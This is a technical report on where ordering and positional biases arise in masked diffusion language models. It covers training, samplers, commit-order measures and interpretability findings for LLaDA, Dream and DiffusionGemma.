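# Where ordering and positional biases arise inside masked diffusion language models

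## How masked diffusion language models generate text, and how their insides are studied

A masked diffusion language model is a neural network that generates text by filling in blanks. It starts with a row of placeholders, called masks, and replaces them with tokens (words or pieces of words) over multiple passes until no masks remain. Most language models today are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time from left to right, and each new token depends only on the tokens before it. Masked diffusion has no built-in direction, so the model can fill in the last word of a sentence first, and every prediction can use text on either side.

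These models favour certain orders when generating tokens, and text at some positions in the context affects their predictions more than text at others. "Bias" here means a systematic tendency of this kind, not social prejudice. Researchers have measured several of these biases but know much less about which parts of the network produce them.

The name "diffusion" comes from image generation, where a model learns to turn noise back into a picture. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) surveys ways of adding noise to text by swapping tokens for random ones, similar ones or masks, and reports that masking has become the predominant choice among open-source models. A separate branch adds noise to continuous vectors instead of tokens, and *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes its revival after some dormant years. The rest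 of this report covers only masking.

### Training on randomly masked text

Training takes a text of $L$ tokens, draws a masking probability $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token by a mask with probability $t$, independently of the others. The network receives the damaged text and outputs, for every masked position, a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The training loss penalises low probabilities for the tokens that originally stood there. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, define it, in slightly different notation, as

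$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in S}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid \tilde{x})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $\tilde{x}$ is its masked version and $S$ is the set of masked positions. The sum runs only over $S$, so it excludes visible tokens. The last factor is the log-probability that the network, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the correct token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, masking probabilities and mask patterns.

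*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains that the weight $1/t$ offsets the number of masks. In a text of 100 tokens, about 10 are masked at $t = 0.1$ and each has weight 10, while about 90 are masked at $t = 0.9$ and each has weight 1.1. The total weight is about 100 in both cases, but a single mask in the nearly complete text counts nine times as much as one in the nearly empty text. This weight also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Older masked language models such as BERT hide a fixed share of the tokens, and their loss does not have this bound.

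Nie and colleagues point out that the loss equals, in expectation, the average loss of a model that predicts tokens one by one in a random order, with every order equally likely. The objective therefore doesn't favor left-to-right or any other order, so if a trained model does, the preference must come from something other than the objective.

### Attention and position

The network is a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It keeps a vector for each position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention carries information between positions. In each layer, position $i$ yields a query vector $q_i$ and position $j$ a key vector $k_j$, and the attention from $i$ to $j$ is

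$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An autoregressive model applies a causal mask, which sets the weight to zero for every $j$ to the right of $i$. (This mask has nothing to do with the mask token.) Masked diffusion models drop the causal mask, so attention runs in both directions.

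Positional encoding supplies word order, which the formula doesn't include. In rotary encoding, which Nie and colleagues use, each layer rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position, so the score for two tokens depends on the distance between them as well as on their content. Because all masks enter the network as the same vector, two masks in the same text would get identical predictions without positional encoding. Any difference in the network's confidence between two masks therefore depends on positional encoding, however much the surrounding words contribute.

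Nie and colleagues were able to omit $t$ as a separate input to the network because the ideal prediction depends only on the visible tokens.

### The denoising loop

Generation reverses the masking. The user sets the length of the answer and the number of steps, and the software places that many masks after the prompt. Each denoising step then has three parts:

1. The network takes the prompt and the partly filled answer and outputs a distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position.
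2. The sampler, a rule outside the network, takes one candidate token per mask, either the likeliest or a random draw.
3. The sampler keeps some of the candidates and turns the rest back into masks.

When a step moves from masking level $t$ to a lower level $s$, the sampler keeps a share $(t-s)/t$ of the candidates on average. Generating five tokens in five steps means keeping one token per step. In the standard scheme, the sampler never changes a token it has kept. The third part is usually called "remasking", which is slightly misleading because it discards only new candidates and leaves earlier tokens alone, as Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*.

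Strictly, the candidates to keep should be chosen at random, because the masking was random. Nie and colleagues found that their base model works better when it keeps the candidates with the highest confidence, meaning the probability the network assigns to each one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces an order. The prompt asks for the capital of France, and the answer has five tokens, counting the full stop, so it could be "The capital is Paris." or "Paris is the capital." On the first pass, the network outputs the following.

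| Position | Likeliest token | Probability | Runner-up | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.61 | Paris | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 2 | capital | 0.52 | is | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 3 | is | 0.56 | the | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Paris | 0.57 | capital | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 5 | . | 0.94 | ! | 0.03 | 0.91 |

A sampler that ranks positions by top probability fills position 5 first, and the network runs again with the full stop in place. The full stop gives little information about the other words, so suppose the other four rows stay the same. Position 1 now has the highest top probability of the four, 0.61, and receives "The", which rules out the competing sentence. On the third pass the remaining confidences rise sharply, say to 0.97 for "Paris", 0.90 for "capital" and 0.88 for "is". If that ranking holds, the positions receive their tokens in the order 5, 1, 4, 2, 3, which is called the commit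 order.

Changing only the sampler can change the order in which positions are filled. Ranking by margin, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, puts position 4 ahead of position 1 on the second pass. Always filling the leftmost mask gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Both rules produce the same sentence as the original rule, from the same network. Sampling all five tokens in one pass, however, could yield "Paris capital is Paris." because each token is drawn from its own position's distribution, regardless of what is drawn at the others.

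Another common criterion is entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads over the vocabulary. The sampler starts with the positions where entropy is lowest. *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) observes that existing decoders differ almost only in how they choose the order, and argues that output quality depends on this choice as well as on the accuracy of the predictions. In theory, if all the network's predictions came from a single consistent joint distribution, the order would not affect the distribution of texts, provided the sampler filled one position at a time, chose each position before drawing its token, and drew that token at random from the predicted distribution.

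Jeon and colleagues show that this last condition separates two procedures that are both called "confidence-based decoding". Top-probability position selection picks the position first and then draws a token there. Low-confidence remasking draws a token at every mask and keeps the draw with the highest probability. The two are equivalent when the sampler always takes the most likely token, but not when it draws tokens at random. In the table above, position selection always begins at position 5, and in 6% of runs it puts something other than a full stop there. Low-confidence remasking begins at position 5 when it draws the full stop there, and in the remaining 6% of runs it almost always begins elsewhere.

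The gap grows with sequence length. Jeon and colleagues give a toy example with 128 independent positions and a vocabulary of 20 tokens, in which the most likely token has probability 0.1. Position selection commits one of the other 19 tokens 90% of the time. Low-confidence remasking does so on its first step only if all 128 draws miss the most likely token, and the probability of that is $0.9^{128}$, or about 0.00014%. They observed the same suppression of less likely tokens in LLaDA, the model of Nie and colleagues. A commit order measured under random draws is therefore of little use unless the paper names the exact procedure.

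### LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from scratch. It comes as a base model and an instruction-tuned model, LLaDA-8B Instruct, which they trained further on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs, masking tokens only in the responses. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, instead converted an autoregressive model into Dream-7B. They started from the finished weights of Qwen2.5-7B, removed the causal mask and continued with masked diffusion training.

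| | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | random | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Diffusion training | 2.3 trillion tokens | 580 billion tokens |
| Weight in the loss | $1/t$ | per token, higher with visible text nearby |
| Source of the prediction for a mask | vector at the same position | vector one position to the left |
| Usual decoding | blocks from left to right (Instruct) | any position |

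The shift by one position comes from Qwen, whose vectors already predicted the next token. The table also shows that the two models differ in training data, loss weights and the position each prediction is read from, as well as in their starting weights, so we can learn little about the effect of conversion alone by comparing them.

Decoding in blocks imposes its own order. The sampler divides the answer into consecutive blocks and fills each one completely before starting the next, so confidence determines the order only within a block. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Nie and colleagues ran the Instruct model with answers of 256 tokens in blocks of 8. Of the 32,640 pairs of positions in such an answer, 31,744 (97%) span two blocks, and in each of these pairs the left position is filled first whatever the network outputs. Measuring the commit order in this setting would therefore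 show almost perfect left-to-right generation because of the block length.

Dream allows more freedom. Ye and colleagues describe settings that move its decoding from nearly left-to-right to fully random.

*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the LLaDA family up to 100 billion parameters. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) presents a discrete diffusion model initialized with weights from Google's autoregressive Gemma 4. The model refines text in blocks of 256 tokens and can still generate autoregressively with only a minor loss of quality.

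### Where an order can come from

An observed commit order can come from the training data, the network or the sampler, and the final text usually does not show which. All three are involved in an experiment by Nie and colleagues, who changed only the sampler for each model and measured accuracy on GSM8K with 512-token answers. The base model solved 52.3% of the problems when the sampler chose positions at random, 64.7% with low-confidence remasking, and 64.4% with remasking combined with blocks of 32 tokens. For the Instruct model, the figures were 72.0%, 12.9% and 73.8%.

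Nie and colleagues attribute the collapse to 12.9% accuracy to padding in the fine-tuning data. To give all examples in a batch the same length, they had padded short responses with end-of-text tokens and trained the model to predict these like any other token. A sampler that prioritizes confident predictions then produces far too many end-of-text tokens. Generating in blocks limits the damage because the sampler must fill the beginning of the answer before it can reach the end. This explanation is plausible and fits the base model, which had no such padding and did not collapse. But the experiment recorded accuracy, not the order in which tokens were committed, and padding was only one part of the fine-tuning that separates the two models. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) later trained a successor, iLLaDA, with a single end token per response.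 They also changed much else and still generate in blocks, so iLLaDA's better scores do not show whether the padding caused the collapse.

The sampler is the easiest of the possible sources of bias to vary. *Cord* (2026), for instance, proposes a decoder that changes the order in which positions receive tokens without changing the network's parameters. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) also treats the schedule as a choice, since a masked diffusion model can in principle fill positions in any order. To learn what the network contributes, a researcher has to fix the sampler and examine the network's confidences directly.

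An ordering bias is a systematic tendency to commit tokens at some positions before others, and it is a property of the network and the sampler together. A network has a positional bias when its predictions depend on where information appears in the context, independent of its content.

A model can have an ordering bias without a positional bias, or the reverse. Suppose a network's predictions stay exactly the same when a clue moves from the first sentence of the prompt to the last. The network has no positional bias with respect to that clue, but if its sampler fills blocks from left to right, the model still has a strong ordering bias. Now suppose a network uses a clue five tokens from the mask but not one five hundred tokens away, and its sampler picks positions at random. This model has a severe positional bias but no ordering bias, because every position is equally likely to be filled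 first. The two biases can also be linked. If nearby text raises confidence, a confidence-based sampler will tend to fill masks next to visible words, though whether this happens in a given model has to be measured.

### Observing the network and intervening in it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two broad approaches. Researchers either take the network apart and ask what each component does, or start from a concept and look for the components that correspond to it. The cases below use methods from both approaches, and nearly all of these methods involve the same two parts of the Transformer.

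The residual stream is a vector maintained at each position. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The vector after the last layer is therefore a sum of contributions from the whole network, and the model computes the token probabilities from it.

An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer. LLaDA-8B has 32 per layer. Each head computes attention weights from its own queries and keys, and uses them to move information from one position's residual stream to another's. The weights are easy to plot, but Sharkey and colleagues warn against reading them as an explanation, because a single head can respond to several unrelated things and research suggests that attention patterns often mislead.

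Several methods leave the computation as it is and only observe it.

Gradient attribution calculates how much a prediction would change if each input token's vector changed slightly. Tokens with large gradients count as influential. The estimate describes only small changes, so replacing the whole token may have a different effect.

A linear probe is a simple predictor trained on a network's internal activations to read off some property, such as whether a position will be among the next to receive a token. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the network uses it. Probes detect correlations rather than causes, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

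The logit lens feeds the residual stream from a middle layer into the output layer, skipping the layers in between. This shows which tokens already rank highest at that depth. In the France example, it could show whether "Paris" ranks first at position 4 from an early layer or only near the last one.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to express a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. They do this because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, while many of the features are easier to interpret, such as one that is active on the names of cities. A feature that is active whenever the model's confidence is high has so far only been shown to correlate with confidence.

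Other methods change something inside the network and record what happens to the output. Only these can show that a component causes an effect.

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, and measuring what gets worse. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, blocked attention to sinks, which are positions that attract far more attention than average, and found only a minor loss of performance. An ablation can understate a component's importance if other components compensate for the loss, or overstate it if a crude removal disrupts unrelated computations.

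Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, and checks how far the second output moves towards the first. For example, a model might have high confidence in "Paris" when a clue is next to the mask and low confidence when the clue is far away. If copying one attention head's output from the run with the nearby clue into the other run restores the high confidence, that head carries at least part of the effect of distance.

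Whether researchers are observing or intervening depends as much on how they use a method as on the method itself. They can find a feature with a sparse autoencoder, or a direction with a probe, and then intervene by changing its value and rerunning the network.

Interventions are harder to interpret in masked diffusion than in a single forward pass, because an intervention at one denoising step can change which token the sampler commits, and that token is part of the input at every later step. A small shift in confidence may therefore change the order in which the rest of the answer is generated, or have no effect if the ranking of the positions stays the same. The cases below include results from single steps and from complete generations, which are different kinds of evidence. Both bear on what inside the network gives some positions higher confidence than others, or makes some parts of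 the context more influential than others.

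## The order in which tokens are filled in

Researchers usually reduce a recorded commit order to a single number. The studies below use two such measures, which can give conflicting results for the same run.

### Measuring order

Kendall's $\tau_b$ compares positions in pairs. A pair is concordant if the sampler filled the left position first, discordant if it filled the right one first, and tied if it filled both in the same step. An answer of $n$ tokens has $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs. With $C$ concordant, $D$ discordant and $T$ tied pairs,

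$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{N\,(N-T)}}$$

Filling in tokens one at a time from left to right gives a value of +1, and going from right to left gives −1. A value near 0 means the order favors neither direction.

Global-ARness@$k$ goes through the run step by step ("AR" stands for autoregressive). It is the share of steps at which the sampler fills one of the $k$ leftmost remaining masks. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, take the measure from earlier work by Gong and colleagues and define it as

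$$\text{Global-ARness@}k = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{c=1}^{L}\mathbb{I}\big[\,p_c \in \text{smallest-}k(M_{c-1})\,\big]$$

Here $L$ is the length of the answer, $p_c$ is the position filled at step $c$, and $M_{c-1}$ is the set of positions still masked just before that step. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues mostly use $k=1$, the strictest setting.

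In the earlier example, the sampler wrote "The capital is Paris." in the order 5, 1, 4, 2, 3.

| Step | Masks before the step | Position filled | Leftmost mask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | no |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 4 | no |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 2 | yes |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | yes |

Three of the five steps fill the leftmost mask, so Global-ARness@1 is 0.6. For $\tau_b$, the concordant pairs are (1,2), (1,3), (1,4) and (2,3), and the other six are discordant. With no ties, $\tau_b$ is $(4-6)/10 = -0.2$. The run is therefore mostly left-to-right by Global-ARness@1 but slightly right-to-left by $\tau_b$. The low $\tau_b$ is largely due to the full stop at position 5, without which it rises to 0.33.

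The 0.6 is also not far above the 0.46 that a random order of five tokens scores on average. That average is high partly because the last step always counts as a hit, since only one mask remains. For 256 tokens, the random average falls to about 0.02.

The measures can disagree far more than this. Suppose a sampler fills positions 2 to 100 in order and then returns to position 1. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are discordant, so $\tau_b$ is 0.96. Global-ARness@1 is 0.01, because only the last step fills the leftmost mask, while Global-ARness@2 is 1, because every step fills one of the two leftmost masks. Results from studies that use different measures are therefore not comparable, and reporting Global-ARness at a single value of $k$ can mislead.

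Ties also cap $\tau_b$ at $\sqrt{1-f}$, where $f$ is the share of all pairs that are tied. For example, a sampler that fills positions 1 and 2 together and then 3 and 4 together never goes backwards, but its $\tau_b$ is only 0.82.

### DiffusionGemma leans left to right

DiffusionGemma, Google's diffusion model built from Gemma 4, fills many tokens at once, so ties in the fill order matter a great deal. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, attached a recorder to the function that the model's sampler uses to accept tokens. The recorder notes the first call at which the sampler accepts a token at each position, without changing the weights or the sampler's choices.

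Asaria and colleagues ran 20 prompts for each of six kinds of task, with five random seeds per prompt, for a total of 600 generations. They used the model's default settings: 256 positions, up to 48 steps, and a sampler that limits the entropy of what it accepts.

| Task | $\tau_b$ | Pairs filled in the same call | Left position first, among the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 28% | about 80% |
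| Code completion (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 49% | about 80% |
| Code writing (MBPP) | 0.60 | 19% | about 84% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 50% | about 83% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 11% | about 77% |
| JSON | −0.04 | 72% | about 46% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it by dividing $\tau_b$ by $\sqrt{1-f}$, which gives $(C-D)/(C+D)$, the balance among pairs that are not tied. The values are approximate because the inputs are averages over many runs.

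In five of the six tasks, when two positions are filled in different calls, the left one is filled first about four times in five. JSON is the exception, with a $\tau_b$ of −0.044 (95% confidence interval from −0.086 to about zero), which Asaria and colleagues describe as approximately independent of position. Nearly three quarters of the pairs in JSON answers are filled simultaneously, in the same call, so this figure is weak evidence about any finer order.

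For comparison, Asaria and colleagues computed $\tau_b$ for an artificial process that fills blocks of 16 tokens strictly from left to right. It scores 0.94 to 0.96 on the maths, code and open-ended answers, far above the real model. They attribute the gap to disorder inside the blocks but concede that much of it is order they could not resolve. For HumanEval, the tied pairs alone limit $\tau_b$ to about 0.71, so the model could not have reached 0.94. For short factual answers, the artificial process scores only 0.41, less than the real model, presumably because most of each answer fits into a single block.

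The model also looks more sequential when its order is measured at a coarser resolution. Asaria and colleagues grouped positions into bins, dated each bin by the first token filled in, and computed $\tau_b$ between bins. On maths problems, $\tau_b$ was 0.59 with bins of 4 tokens, 0.64 with 8, 0.70 with 16, 0.79 with 32 and 0.91 with 64. Larger bins hide more of the disorder inside them, and at 64 tokens the whole canvas has only four bins. After an earlier run with two seeds, they had described the model as working through blocks of 16 tokens, but they withdrew that description when the larger run showed no jump at 16.

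End-of-text padding can reverse the result. When an answer is short, DiffusionGemma's sampler accepts the padding after it early, and $\tau_b$ is about −0.9 if the padding is included. For example, suppose an answer has four words followed by four padding tokens, and the sampler fills the padding from right to left and then the words from left to right. Then $\tau_b$ is +1 for the words alone but −0.57 over all eight positions. Asaria and colleagues therefore counted only positions that ended up with real content.

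Unlike the standard sampler, theirs sometimes takes back tokens it has filled in. They counted 4,524 reversals, and only 220 of the 600 generations had none. In those 220, the values were similar (0.58 compared with 0.51 for maths, 0.39 compared with 0.43 for HumanEval), so the reversals do not seem to cause the leftward tendency.

Asaria and colleagues describe DiffusionGemma as a masked model. Their recordings can't confirm this, because the accepted positions would look the same if the open positions held random tokens instead of masks. The order they measured is valid in either case, but the symmetry argument at the end of this section applies only to masks.

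Filling in the most confident positions first makes sense only if confident predictions are more likely to be correct. On GSM8K, a correct answer had lower entropy at commitment than a wrong one in about 75% of comparisons. On factual questions the figure was 47%, no better than chance, but it was based on only nine errors.

### LLaDA starts at the edges

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models*, found a different order in LLaDA-8B Instruct. They gave it GSM8K problems with 256-token answers, filled one position per step, chosen by confidence, and plotted how often each position had been filled by each step. Positions at both ends filled early and the middle last, so the plot is U-shaped. Huang and colleagues always took the most likely token, so the two procedures that Jeon and colleagues distinguish are the same here.

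Huang and colleagues found the U shape on every benchmark they plotted, including code, science questions and Sudoku. They also found it when they ranked positions by entropy or margin. They conclude that it comes from the network's probabilities rather than the choice of score, which is reasonable, although all three scores favor certainty in some form.

In their appendix, Huang and colleagues give two causes for tokens being filled in from the edges inwards. Training texts begin and end with special tokens in predictable places, so the network is confident there from the start. Once the edges are filled, they argue, a local positional bias in attention raises confidence next to visible tokens, so the filling spreads inwards.

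In a test of this spreading on 100 GSM8K problems, one token was placed in the empty answer before decoding began. The token was a space, "the" or a full stop, placed a quarter or three quarters of the way through. In each case, the early commits clustered around the inserted token as well as the edges, then spread outwards from it.

This test is an intervention, so it shows that a visible token makes the model more likely to commit nearby tokens next. It does not show that attention is responsible, because Huang and colleagues neither measured nor altered attention in the test. They cite other papers for attention's local bias. Neighbouring words in ordinary text also constrain one another more than distant words do, so a good predictor could become more confident near visible text whatever its attention pattern. The choice of tokens is some evidence against this explanation, since a lone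 space carries little information about its neighbours. Establishing whether attention is responsible would require changing the attention while holding the text fixed.

The prompt ends where the answer begins, so the first masks of an answer always have visible text beside them. This can explain early filling at the left edge, again without a special token.

**Trivial tokens.** Huang and colleagues also report that the sampler favours common tokens with little meaning, such as spaces, line breaks, "the" and punctuation. These made up 41.7% of the tokens from the diffusion model and 20.9% of those from the autoregressive Qwen-2.5-7B. The shares were 49.0% and 33.7% with a broader list that included all common function words, and 8.9% and 7.2% for whitespace alone.

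These shares measure how often the models write trivial tokens, not when they write them. Every position eventually receives a token, so a model that uses more punctuation would have a higher share in any order. Huang and colleagues also plot the share at each step and describe it as nearly 40% throughout decoding. If the share does stay level, trivial tokens are common at every stage, but the sampler doesn't place them especially early.

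An intervention gives better evidence that the timing matters. Whenever the sampler chose a trivial token, Huang and colleagues rejected it with probability $p$ and picked a position with a non-trivial prediction instead. Accuracy on GSM8K rose steadily with $p$. One of their examples suggests why. The problem required 20 × 35 = 700, but the sampler filled in a comma before it had filled in the digit to the comma's left. Numbers below 1,000 have no comma, and the model went on to write $3,050.

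To correct the order, UNCODE multiplies each position's confidence by two weights. The first, $e^{-\lambda i}$, shrinks as the position $i$ increases, which favours positions further left. The second is the negative logarithm of the predicted token's frequency in a large corpus, capped at 10, which favours rare tokens. Neither weight changes the network. The table shows accuracy in per cent for LLaDA-8B Instruct.

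| Rule for choosing positions | GSM8K | HumanEval | Sudoku | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.8 | 15.2 | 2.2 | 21.3 |
| Highest confidence | 59.1 | 27.4 | 23.8 | 33.6 |
| Highest confidence within blocks | 77.9 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 35.7 |
| Strict left-to-right, with the frequency weight | 78.2 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| UNCODE | 79.2 | 42.1 | 29.8 | 42.7 |

UNCODE scores 9.1 points higher on average than choosing tokens by confidence alone. On Dream-7B, the average rises by 12.9 points, from 27.2 to 40.1, and GSM8K accuracy rises from 45.4% to 76.4%.

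Most of this gain comes from pushing the order to the left. Huang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.25 for five of the seven tasks, which means that a position ten places further right needs a score about twelve times as high to be chosen. They set it to 0.5 for Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and to 0 for Sudoku, which turns off the positional weight. UNCODE beats strict left-to-right filling by 5.6 points on average, but 4.3 of those points come from Sudoku, and the average difference over the other six tasks is about 1.6 points.

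So strictly left-to-right decoding loses little on maths and code but is useless for Sudoku. The edge-first order is harmful when a solution has to build up in steps. Huang and colleagues observed the sampler committing answer tokens while their entropy was still high, before it had generated the reasoning that should have led to them.

The effect of the frequency weight is harder to judge. UNCODE without the positional weight averages 34.9% in the ablation, but the table of $\lambda$ values gives 28.3% for what appears to be the same setting, with HumanEval at 7.9%, well below plain confidence. If the lower figure is right, holding back trivial tokens hurts performance unless something else controls the order.

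### Neighbours follow neighbours

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Early Decisions Matter*, describe another order for the same model and benchmark. They also used 256-token answers, but with 128 steps, so the sampler filled two positions at a time. On average, it began at the last position. It then filled positions close to those already filled, moving back towards the prompt. They call this tendency to fill nearby positions "proximity bias" and the result a reverse-autoregressive process.

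The model usually fills the last position with an end-of-text token, then confidently predicts end-of-text for the neighbouring positions too. On average, 144.6 of the 256 positions were end-of-text, and for most of the run these tokens made up over half of those newly committed. Real content appeared only in the final stages, in the remaining positions.

More sampling steps made this worse. With fewer steps, the sampler must fill more positions at each step, so it fills some with tokens other than end-of-text. Reducing the number of steps lowered the average number of end-of-text tokens to 99 and improved accuracy, whereas accuracy normally improves with more steps.

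Kim and colleagues then tested how much the start of a run affects the result. They cut the number of steps to 32, so that each step filled eight positions, and added randomness in two ways. Drawing tokens at random throughout the run gave 45.0% accuracy on GSM8K for a single attempt. Choosing positions at random only at the start, and always taking the most likely token, gave 52.5%. Choosing positions at random at step 9, 17 or 25 sharply reduced accuracy.

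A further experiment generated 256 runs per problem from different starting positions and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. It kept the first four steps of up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect runs and generated eight new endings for each. With randomly drawn tokens, 69.1% of the endings were correct when the first four steps came from a correct run, and 36.1% when they came from an incorrect one. With randomly chosen positions, the figures were 50.2% and 34.4%.

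Those four steps set 32 tokens as well as their positions, so the gap reflects both early content and early order. Good starts are also more common on easy problems than on hard ones, which may widen the gap. But Kim and colleagues report only slightly more incorrect runs than correct ones, so difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

When a model fills neighbouring positions first, an early mistake spreads locally, because the positions closest to it are filled next and the standard sampler cannot go back to correct it. *Lookahead Unmasking Elicits Accurate Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that models tend to fill positions near those already filled. In its test on 2,000 simple arithmetic problems, the model was less certain about later predictions after a deliberately inserted wrong token than after the correct one. The test measured certainty, so it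 does not show how often a second error follows.

Kim and colleagues' remedy does not change the network. They train a small planner to choose which positions to fill first, and they lower the priority of end-of-text tokens early in generation. They report substantial gains on reasoning and planning tasks.

### Sampler, network and training data

These results do not show a single typical order. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues find that LLaDA fills in tokens from both ends, while Kim and colleagues find that it fills them in from the right. The two studies use different numbers of positions per step, and both report averages over many problems. If some runs began at the left and others at the right, the average would be U-shaped even though no single run worked from both ends. Plots of individual runs, or $\tau_b$ for content tokens only, would help distinguish these possibilities.

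Huang and colleagues say that Dream also fills the edges early, but Li and colleagues measured a Global-ARness@1 of 0.92 for it under confidence-based decoding. At that score, Dream fills the leftmost remaining mask in 92 of every 100 steps, which is too often for an answer that grows from both ends. Differences in answer length, padding or prompts may explain the discrepancy. Accuracy figures for LLaDA suggest that such details matter. With 512-token answers and no blocks, Huang and colleagues report 58.2% on GSM8K, whereas Nie and colleagues had reported 12.9%.

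The sampler's contribution to ordering bias is the easiest to establish. Li and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the rule for choosing which mask to fill next. Always filling the leftmost mask gives a Global-ARness of 1 by definition. Choosing at random brought it close to zero, and accuracy on GSM8K and on harder maths problems collapsed. A confidence rule has no built-in preference for any position, so when it produces a Global-ARness of 0.92 in Dream, the network's confidence must be highest at the leftmost mask nearly every time.

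LLaDA scored 0.73, but Li and colleagues decoded it in blocks to keep its output usable, and the blocks themselves impose some order. The blocks can't account for the whole score. If tokens were filled in randomly within each block, the expected score would be 0.13 for blocks of 32 tokens and 0.34 for blocks of 8. Unless the blocks were very short, most of the 0.73 reflects the network's ranking within them.

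Li and colleagues trace that ranking to the training data. They split a text into segments $s_1,\dots,s_N$ and measure how much the earlier segments help an autoregressive model to predict the next one, beyond what the prompt $x$ already tells it:

$$\text{SeqDep} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\Big(\log p(s_n\mid x, s_{<n}) - \log p(s_n\mid x)\Big)$$

A value of zero would mean that the segments are independent given the prompt, so a model could write them in parallel. Li and colleagues found high values in both FineWeb, a collection of web text, and OpenR1-Math, a set of long worked solutions. In OpenR1-Math, the values rose towards the end of the solutions.

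These values show that the parts of a text depend on one another, but not that the dependence runs from left to right. By Bayes' rule, the quantity in brackets equals $\log p(s_{<n}\mid x, s_n) - \log p(s_{<n}\mid x)$, provided all the probabilities come from one consistent distribution. The next segment and the earlier ones are therefore equally informative about each other. A high score explains why filling everything at once fails, but it is as consistent with a right-to-left order as with a left-to-right one.

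Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence. When Li and colleagues trained the models further on long worked solutions, Global-ARness rose from 0.73 to 0.81 in LLaDA and from 0.92 to 0.93 in Dream, where it had little room to increase. The change came from the data, since the decoding rule stayed the same. Training on solutions of similar length without sequential structure would test whether that structure in particular caused the change.

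Li and colleagues' own method, NAP, partly achieves this. They fine-tuned models on 103,000 examples, each with several independent lines of reasoning, and these models did better under parallel decoding than models trained on ordinary worked solutions. But NAP also uses a decoding rule that forces parallel updates, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

The padding in LLaDA's fine-tuning data more clearly shapes the order, since it consists of runs of end-of-text tokens, and Kim and colleagues saw such runs fill in first. Most plausibly, the data make certain tokens predictable in certain places, the network learns to be more confident about them there, and the sampler uses these differences in confidence to set the order. No experiment here varied the data, the network and the sampler all separately.

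### The symmetry of a fully masked answer

At the first denoising step, the answer contains only masks, so the sampler has not yet made any choices that could influence the network's confidences. This makes it the best step for studying where differences between positions come from.

Without positional encoding, all masks would get identical predictions. In the first layer, they form the same query and compare it with the same keys, so they get the same attention weights and the same weighted average of value vectors, the content that attention passes along. The rest of the layer processes each position separately with the same weights, so all masks leave it with identical vectors, and the same is true of every later layer. Their confidences are therefore exactly equal, and the sampler cannot use them to rank the masks. Whatever the training data or prompt, masks in a fully masked answer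 can differ in confidence only because the model encodes their positions.

LLaDA's rotary encoding supplies position in a restricted way. It changes the score between mask $i$ and token $j$ to

$$\frac{q^\top R_{j-i}\,k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. The value vectors stay unrotated, so position can affect only how much weight each token receives.

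With no prompt or other visible token, all value vectors are identical. A weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights, so the vectors at all positions stay identical through every layer, even with rotary encoding. A network of this kind could not distinguish the first position of a fully masked text from the last, and would need at least one visible token to break the symmetry.

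In practice, the prompt helps distinguish masks by position, because a mask's distance from the prompt changes how much attention it gives each prompt token. The right end of the text also has an effect, because attention to other masks reduces attention to the prompt, and a mask near the end has fewer masks to its right. Deeper layers can use these differences to estimate each mask's position.

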